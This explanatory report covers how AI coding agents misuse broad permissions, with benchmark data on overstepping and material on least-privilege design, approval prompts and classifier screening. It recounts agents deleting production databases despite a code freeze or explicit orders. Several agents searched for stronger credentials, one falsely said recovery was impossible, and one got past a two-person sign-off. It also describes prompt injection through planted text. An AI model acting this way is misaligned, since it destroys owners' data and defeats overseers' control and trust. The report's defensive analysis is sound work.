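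Even checkers that keep up with the volume miss some harmful changes. Suppose people submit 1,000 changes a day, 2 per cent of them are harmful, and the checker misses 5 per cent of the harmful ones. One harmful change gets through each day. If agents raise the volume to 10,000, checking agents keep pace, and both rates stay the same, ten harmful changes get through each day. To get back to one, the checkers would have to miss only 0.5 per cent. A company can speed up checking by running more agents, but improving accuracy is harder because copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same errors.

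Some work has no good test. An agent could check an arXiv paper's references and perhaps its calculations, but deciding whether a thin paper adds anything to its field takes judgment. If a person has to confirm the agent's verdict, that person's time again limits how fast the work gets done, and people get tired when they approve long series of decisions.

Faster checking also helps less when another step takes most of the time. If maintainers need two days to write a fix and owners need five to install it, an agent that writes the fix instantly only shortens the total from seven days to five. Agents could also install fixes, but owners would have to let them change live servers at high speed, and a faulty update could reach every server before anyone stopped it. That risk may be worth taking for a flaw like PHP2Shell.

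## The assumption that operators use discretion with their permissions

Most employees can do far more on their employer's computers than the employer wants them to. A clerk at an online shop may be able to refund every order in the database, and an engineer may be able to delete the database. Employers tolerate this because they expect people to use only the permissions a task calls for, and to ask somebody before doing anything drastic. An agent working through the same account has all of these permissions but may not use them with the same discretion.

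### Permitted and acceptable actions

Let P be the set of actions that a system permits an operator to take, and A the set that the organisation would accept. The risk lies in the part of P that falls outside A:

expected yearly loss = sum of p(a) × c(a), over every action a that is in P but not in A

Here p(a) is how many times a year the operator is likely to take action a, and c(a) is the cost each time. An employer can reduce the loss by removing permissions, which shrinks the set of actions the operator can take, or by keeping p(a) low with training and the threat of dismissal.

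Suppose 50 engineers can delete the customer database, and each would do so by mistake once in 1,000 years. The company should expect one deletion every 20 years, and may reasonably decide to accept that risk. If an agent with the same permission makes the mistake once in 10,000 tasks and completes 100,000 tasks a year, the company should expect ten deletions a year.

Removing permissions takes work because somebody has to predict what each job will require. An employee with too few permissions can't work and complains, but usually nothing happens when an employee has too many. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8 per cent had more permissions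 than they needed.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background write standing rules for an agent that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private information. For each category, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later.

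The set of acceptable actions also changes from task to task. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding agent connects to GitHub with an older type of access token, which works in every repository (project folder) its user can reach. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works in all of them, the token permits about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two.

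A person with this token would have little reason to open the other 49 repositories, and might have to explain it if somebody checked the logs. Some earlier access systems relied on people worrying about such checks. They gave employees a budget of risky permissions, which employees had reason to use carefully because running out quickly made an audit more likely. Parkinson and colleagues argue that the system itself must enforce the budget for an agent, because an agent has "no fear of audit".

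### Why agents break soft rules

A soft rule is a limit stated in words that no mechanism enforces. It tells people which permitted actions the organisation would not accept. One example is a code freeze, which is an announcement that nobody should change the software for a while. Other examples are warnings in documents and naming conventions, such as putting "prod" in the name of a production database, the live database that customers depend on. A manager can issue a soft rule in a minute, and it can cover things that no permission setting could express, such as "leave the accounts alone until the auditors have gone".

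An agent may miss the rule. An email about a code freeze does not reach an agent that has no access to email. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, and Bellay and colleagues warn that during long tasks an overloaded agent can lose track of safety instructions it has already received.

An agent may also misread the rule. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article for the cloud host Railway, Abdelwahab points out that people know "production" and "staging" (a copy for testing changes) mean different things, even when the system treats them identically. An agent may not know this, or may be wrong about which one it is working on.

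The most awkward case is an agent that understands the rule and breaks it to finish the job. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that its Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Stating the rule more clearly seems unlikely to help much in those cases.

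People also break soft rules. Pilots, for example, must obey a resolution advisory, but nothing stops them from flying the other way, and in European radar data they flew about 45 per cent of advisories incorrectly. Most employers have a fair idea of which rules their staff ignore, but they have had less time to learn this about agents.

### Three deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. Replit hosted both the app and its database, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and the agent had permission to change the live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the production database anyway, including records on 1,206 executives and 1,196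 companies.

Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, according to Wang and colleagues. The agent then incorrectly told him that it could not be undone. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and Replit recovered the data.

A Replit agent working in development was able to delete production data, which the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to Dhaka Stream. Lemkin complained mainly that the agent had ignored his orders. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what happened. Bellay and colleagues note that agents struggle to diagnose or describe their own actions, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

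The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential did not match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, on Railway. It searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

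One request from an AI agent deleted a production database and its backups, which the hosting provider Railway kept in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

The soft rule in this case, as the agent quoted it afterwards, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. An engineer would see, though, that a ban on erasing code history also covers erasing the customers' data. Crane writes that the project also had its own safety rules, so the soft rule's wording may not have been decisive.

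PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups elsewhere, which the deletion did not affect.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited and that every one was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, including one for a single project and environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Based on that list, Railway seems to be right that PocketOS could have used a token that worked only in staging. But the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, not what it can do there, so Crane still has a point that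 a token for managing domains should not be able to delete a volume.

When people deleted volumes through Railway's dashboard, the company already kept the volumes for 48 hours in case they changed their minds, but deletion requests from programs took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through such a request on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Treating the requests differently made sense when a request from a program meant that a person had written and probably tested a script, but agents send requests the same way and decide what to do as they go.

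The third case is the 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, in which the coding agent Kiro got past a two-person sign-off. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected.

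Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited. The event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. But a senior employee quoted by The Decoder said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable". Fortune (2026) adds that an internal Amazon document on a later series of incidents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but no longer did by the time of the meeting it was prepared for.

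Both sides can be right because they describe different parts of the risk. The agent's judgment determined how likely it was to take one of the unacceptable actions that the access controls made possible. Amazon is correct that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might have been less likely to do it. Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to fix a test system, but most engineers would hesitate to try it on a service that customers were using.

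Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it no longer wants to rely on the operator's discretion, whether the operator is a person or an AI agent.

### The confused deputy

Nobody was attacking Replit, PocketOS or Amazon, but excess permissions become more dangerous when an outsider can influence how a program uses them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority acts on instructions from someone who lacks it.

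A company's backup program might be able to read every file and copy any of them to any folder a user names. An employee who is not allowed to see the payroll asks it to copy the payroll file to a personal folder. The file system allows this because the program has permission to read the file. The usual remedy is for the program to check whether the user is allowed to see the file.

This remedy is harder to apply to an agent because the planted instruction can be inside the material the agent is working on. If an invoice contains the sentence "forward the payroll file to this address", an ordinary accounting program treats it as a string of characters. A language model works out what to do from a single body of text that includes the user's request, the company's rules and the invoice. It has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences are instructions. Anyone who can put text where the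 agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a code comment, can therefore try to use the agent's permissions, which is known as prompt injection.

The GitHub token described earlier makes such an attack possible. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which an instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. A human programmer would probably dismiss a public comment asking for the company's private code. People do fall for fraudulent emails, but they tend to be suspicious of requests unrelated to their task.

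Stealing data in this way requires an agent that can read untrusted text, access private data, and send something out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, but taking away access to a private file after the agent has read it doesn't help, because the contents are still in the text the model is working with. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose counting everything an agent has had access to since its session began, including anything it can no longer access.

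Models have become harder to fool with prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 got the best result so far on an outside company's test of these attacks, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists them significantly better than its predecessor. But an attacker can keep rewording the injected instruction, and only one attempt has to succeed.

### How often agents exceed the task

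In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurement of agents doing more than a harmless request authorised. They wrote 500 scenarios in which an agent could complete the task without doing anything unauthorised, and ran them about 7,500 times across four coding products and six models. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, some project files and an old-looking file called ".env.old", which holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

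A program checked each run for actions outside the task, such as deleting the wrong file or reading a sensitive one. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one such action for the three models that Qu and colleagues tested in every product.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
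| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the task in 1.1 per cent of runs in one product and 27.7 per cent in another, so the software around the model made a large difference. OpenHands tends to ask before continuing, while the other three products carry on. Asking first did not seem to reduce the number of tasks it completed. It finished about 75 per cent, against 70 per cent for Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

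The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because people who rechecked a sample of 50 runs agreed with only about three-quarters of the violations the program had flagged. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario. Qu and colleagues also ran the tests without the permission classifiers that some products use to screen actions.

The same study shows that soft rules can work. In 76 scenarios run on Claude Code, Qu and colleagues compared a prompt that stated what the agent was authorised to do with an otherwise identical prompt that did not. Removing the statement raised the rate of overstepping from between 0 and 4 per cent to between 16 and 21 per cent, depending on the model. The effect was much weaker in a broader set of scenarios where other features also varied, falling from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points for one model. Writing down the limits takes little effort and is clearly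 worth doing, but users rarely list everything an agent should leave alone.

There is little other evidence on harmless tasks. A survey of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only this one paper that measured the problem. A related test, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), gave agents a choice between an ordinary tool and a more powerful one when the ordinary tool was enough. Of 11 agents, 6 chose the powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. They did so more often after the ordinary tool temporarily failed, much as the PocketOS agent looked for a stronger token when its own credential did not work.

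Newer models do much better in their developers' tests. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25 per cent of Anthropic's tests for destructive actions on production systems, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings. Its successor, Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, failed 8.2 per cent, and the later Mythos Preview failed 0.8 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives models a difficult or impossible task and checks whether they go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it 48 per cent of the time, and its successor, Astra, never did. On OpenAI's wider test of safe computer use, the failure rate was 22 per cent for Sol, 9.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.4 per cent for Astra. OpenAI picked tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour, so these models would fail less often in everyday work.

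In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, unwanted behaviour that included working with checks disabled occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses from the model). At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million completions a month could still see up to 100 such cases. Whether any of them causes serious harm depends largely on what the agent has permission to do.

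### Narrower permissions

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 and which holds that a program should have only the permissions it needs to do its job. *SkillScope* (2026) applies this to agents by treating the job as the current task, because the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives developers similar advice.

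A company can apply the principle at several points. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on which tools an agent can see, when it can use them (only if the current step needs them), and the details of each request, such as the recipient or the amount. Other limits apply to how much data comes back and what the agent can pass on to its helpers. A limit on amounts would have helped the shop in the refund example, since permission to issue refunds of up to $50 is much safer than permission to issue any refund.

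Companies assign permissions to human staff by role partly because setting them by hand for every task would take far too long. An agent's task already arrives as text, so another program can read it and predict which permissions the agent will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 tasks from an imaginary company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. Noyan trained a model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100, counting the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the safest. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted total of permissions, and adding predictions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

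The drawback was that 21 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Using a larger commercial model to predict permissions reduced this number to 11, but that model granted more unnecessary ones. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny necessary permissions in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks while keeping its grants precise, and neither model met both conditions at any setting. A task that lacks a necessary permission either fails or waits for a person to approve it. The prediction is also vulnerable to planted text, because anyone who can alter the task description can influence which permissions the agent receives.

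Parkinson and colleagues propose making permissions temporary and limiting them with a budget. An agent starts with very few permissions and borrows more by drawing on the budget, which refills over time. Permission to read might have a weight of 1, to write 3 and to change settings 9. Because it is dangerous to combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world, the system multiplies the weight by 1.5 if the session already involves one of them and by 3 if it involves two. It refuses to add the third, however much of the budget is left. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use while it plans, so it can look for a way to do the task that uses less.

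Nobody has tested the whole design, but there is some evidence that showing agents how powerful each tool is would help. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios. Showing this information reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, it mainly delayed the unnecessary use until the ordinary tools had failed. With an added instruction to prefer weaker tools, the best-performing setup completed 51.1 per cent of scenarios without using a risky tool, up from 18.8 per cent. This is a big improvement, but removing the risky tool would still be safer.

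Narrow permissions also cannot separate actions that the system cannot distinguish. An agent asked to tidy a folder needs permission to delete files there, and that permission covers both the junk and the only copy of the passwords. A company could protect the password file individually, but only if someone knew the file was important, and that person would probably have moved it already.

### Test environments and undoable actions

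A company can limit the damage from an agent's mistaken deletions by having the agent work on a copy. Replit separated its development and production databases after the Lemkin incident, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but it did not help because the agent could reach a token that worked in production. The separation has to cover credentials as well as data, including old credentials left in files.

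A test environment has to be realistic to expose faults before production, but a realistic one costs money to run and may contain copies of customers' personal data. Some jobs also can't stay in a test environment. An agent that settles refunds eventually has to issue real ones, and an agent that repairs a failing service has to work on that service.

Making actions reversible has the advantage that nobody needs to predict which ones will be mistakes. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has applied its 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those that programs request. In the design described by Abdelwahab, the system sets a time for the deletion and leaves the data in place until then. Undoing the mistake works if

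time to notice < length of the delay

Crane complained to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. That would be too short for a mistake that nobody notices until the end of the month, such as a missing table of old invoices. With a longer delay, the company has to pay to store more unwanted data, and it keeps personal information for longer after a customer has asked for it to be deleted.

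The agent must also be unable to destroy the means of recovery. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups because they were in the volume that the agent deleted, so Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Replit's rollback feature discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including work the user wanted to keep. Even when the data is recovered, its absence can cause problems in the meantime. Customers of the rental firms arrived on Saturday morning, and the firms had no record of their bookings.

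Some actions cannot be undone. Stripe cannot recall a completed refund, and nobody can take back what a stranger has read in a leaked file. A company can hold these actions in a queue for an hour so that someone can cancel them before they take effect, but customers then wait an hour longer for every refund, including the correct ones.

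## The assumption that a human reviewer will catch the error

A company can make an agent ask a person before taking an action that is hard to undo. This request, called an approval prompt, slows the agent down and leaves the final decision to human judgment, but it protects the company only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. In two experiments from 2026, people who reviewed agents' actions one by one stopped about one in seven bad actions in the first experiment and three in five in the second.

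### From the agent's request to the reviewer's click

Suppose the online shop's agent tries to refund $180 for a broken vase. The software around the agent checks whether the refund is on a list of actions that need no approval. If it isn't, the software holds the refund and shows a reviewer the customer's name, the amount and the agent's reason. Clicking "allow" sends the refund to the payment service, while clicking "deny" means the agent has to try something else. Some products also offer "don't ask again", which approves later requests of the same kind in advance.

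The software has to hold an action until a person approves it, because an instruction to the agent is a soft rule that it may not follow. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" on her inbox. The agent began deleting messages anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components, which apply to the refund as follows:

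- Knowledge: the reviewer understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, for instance that it accepts any photograph of a broken vase as proof.
- Observation: the reviewer can see enough of the action and the steps behind it. The amount alone does not reveal that the customer claimed for the same vase last month.
- Control: the reviewer can direct the agent, for example by requiring a photograph before any refund above $100.
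- Intervention: the reviewer can step in before the harm occurs. Someone who receives 200 requests in an hour has 18 seconds for each.

According to Passi and Singh, the companies that build agents tend to give reviewers ways to intervene but neglect what reviewers know and can observe. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need almost half an hour to read the messages and check an answer of two city names.

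Checking only the answer is quicker, but it can miss errors, as Passi and Singh saw during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, but when the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, to represent the whole group.

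In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher could quickly check the labels on a graph, where the left and right legs should alternate. But one programming language the laboratory used counts from zero and another counts from one. If an agent overlooks this, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph still looks plausible. These cases all come from one laboratory, so they show how errors get past a reviewer but not how often.

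### Bainbridge and the unpractised operator

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the main one: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most.

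If one in ten of an agent's requests is wrong, a reviewer who handles 50 a day sees five errors a day and soon learns what they look like. If another agent gets only one in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer sees an error about once every 20 working days and has little reason to expect it. The second agent is still safer, even if the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the first agent's errors and only 10 per cent of the second's, because an error then gets through about every 22 working days instead of every two. But a company that assumes its reviewer will still catch 90 per cent after it switches to the second agent will let through nine times as many errors as it expects.

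Some of the older evidence that people defer to machines comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did, although other instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

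Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contradictory evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. A clearer display could help someone who didn't look, but it may do little for someone who saw the evidence but trusted the machine over it. People can also trust a machine too little, as pilots sometimes do with resolution advisories.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents wear down the people who oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking each step as an expert would, and the agent produces text faster than they can read it. Users fall back on quick impressions and get less practice at the work they delegate. Training agents on these users' approvals may then reward whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.

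Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that supports parts of this argument: an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, brain measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of losing touch with their code. Little of it measures people supervising agents, and they describe the brain evidence as initial and the training loop as potential. Their claim that current agent design damages oversight goes beyond these findings. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure whether they got worse at reviewing.

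They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow and authorise as it unfolds. This makes supervising an agent harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

### How often people approve

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. They seem to think harder about a plan than about a single command,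 although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for experienced users. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They appear to stop checking every action and step in when something looks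 wrong, but the figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

A summary of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, adds that on the most complex tasks the agent paused to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Much of the supervision therefore depends on whether the agent recognises that it needs help.

Anthropic also tested reviewers directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

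The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the results in support of a product change. The fall to 5 per cent may also partly reflect which testers reached their fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Still, these problems seem unlikely to fully explain such a low figure. The decline within a session is evidence of fatigue or habit, but not of the lasting loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues worry about.

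People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these excessive actions. They were also selective, as 88 per cent allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

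Yan's study took about 11 minutes, its prompts described each action in plain language, and problems were common. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones. A programmer's working day is probably closer to the Anthropic study, though with more at stake.

### What people miss when they look

Reviewers also miss errors when checking is their main task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants could watch the agent, read descriptions of its steps and look at screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent couldn't find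 the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The two displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

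The third study tested a new display based on the list. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher than that of people using the old display. The estimate is rough because the study had so few participants, but it suggests that a display can make reviewers feel better informed without making them much more accurate.

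For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The researchers and twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly checked its work afterwards, using shortcuts such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

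The developers reviewed code more or less carefully depending on the stakes. One approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. But reviewing took effort because they had not written the code. One developer spent quite some time trying to change a font size. When developers asked the agent to fix something, they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts.

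These shortcuts save time and probably work on most days. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the problem, which is when the company needs a reviewer.

### Twenty requests and a second reviewer

Even a very good reviewer will probably miss something eventually. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 per cent of harmful requests, and each catch is independent of the others. The probability of catching all of 20 harmful requests is

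0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the reviewer's misses are independent, a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of harmful requests has a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one out of 20. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching all 20, the reviewer would have to catch 99.7 per cent of harmful requests.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because people have bad days. A reviewer who catches everything on half of all days and 90 per cent on the rest still averages 95 per cent. If all 20 requests arrive on one day, the chance of catching every one rises to 56 per cent, but on a bad day the reviewer misses two on average.

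Companies often require a second reviewer for important changes. The benefit depends on how the two reviewers' errors are related:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

If two reviewers each miss 5 per cent of 10,000 harmful changes and their errors are unrelated, 25 changes get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first misses, 250 get through. If the second misses all of it, 500 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

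When the same AI model writes and reviews a change, its errors in the two tasks are likely to be related. Suppose a shop allows refunds "within 30 days", meaning 30 days from delivery, but an agent writes software that counts from the order date. Another copy of the model, checking the software against the policy, may well read the phrase the same way and find nothing wrong. A similar model from another company might too, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

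Tests don't help if the agent writes them, because they will be based on the agent's own reading of the policy. A second copy of the model can still catch slips, such as a mistyped variable name, that the model would not make every time.

Agents can also reduce the number of people who understand a change. If an engineer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, only one person has thought about it, rather than the two who would have if another engineer had written it. The engineer approving it also wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its work.

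### Fewer prompts

Yan tested two ways of showing people fewer prompts, which could help if they stop paying attention because they see too many. In one, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other 10, including all seven that went too far, to 44 participants. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, slightly less than participants who were asked about every action.

Another 35 participants wrote standing rules in advance. Their prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but they blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that went too far. Participants had usually told the agent to ask before taking these actions, but they approved two-thirds of the ones it asked about. Rules that allowed too much caused fewer than half of the failures. The rules didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time participants spent writing them.

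Yan's results are evidence against the idea that people automatically use the attention they save to examine the remaining prompts more closely. They are weaker evidence about fatigue, because 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Asking users to approve larger decisions may work better than just asking them less often. Claude Code's users pushed back on plans far more than on individual commands, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of work into agreeing on a plan before the agent started. But approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, so something still has to check the individual actions.

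### Automated screening

Since August 2026, Anthropic has made automated screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. Anthropic describes how this "auto mode" handles an action:

1. The software immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. Other actions go to a classifier, here a second AI model that decides whether to block them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
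3. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again with more careful reasoning and may allow it.
4. If the action remains blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

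In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had presumably made the same mistake, as one would expect when similar models do both jobs.

Anthropic makes the classifier more independent by giving it only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the withheld material made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. But if a command cancels a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's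 number or made it up.

Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown its testers, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them. The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how the decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers refused only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. The 5 per cent figure is based on only six refusals, but it suggests that people tend to miss the same commands as a classifier, which would make a human a poor backup for it.

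Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

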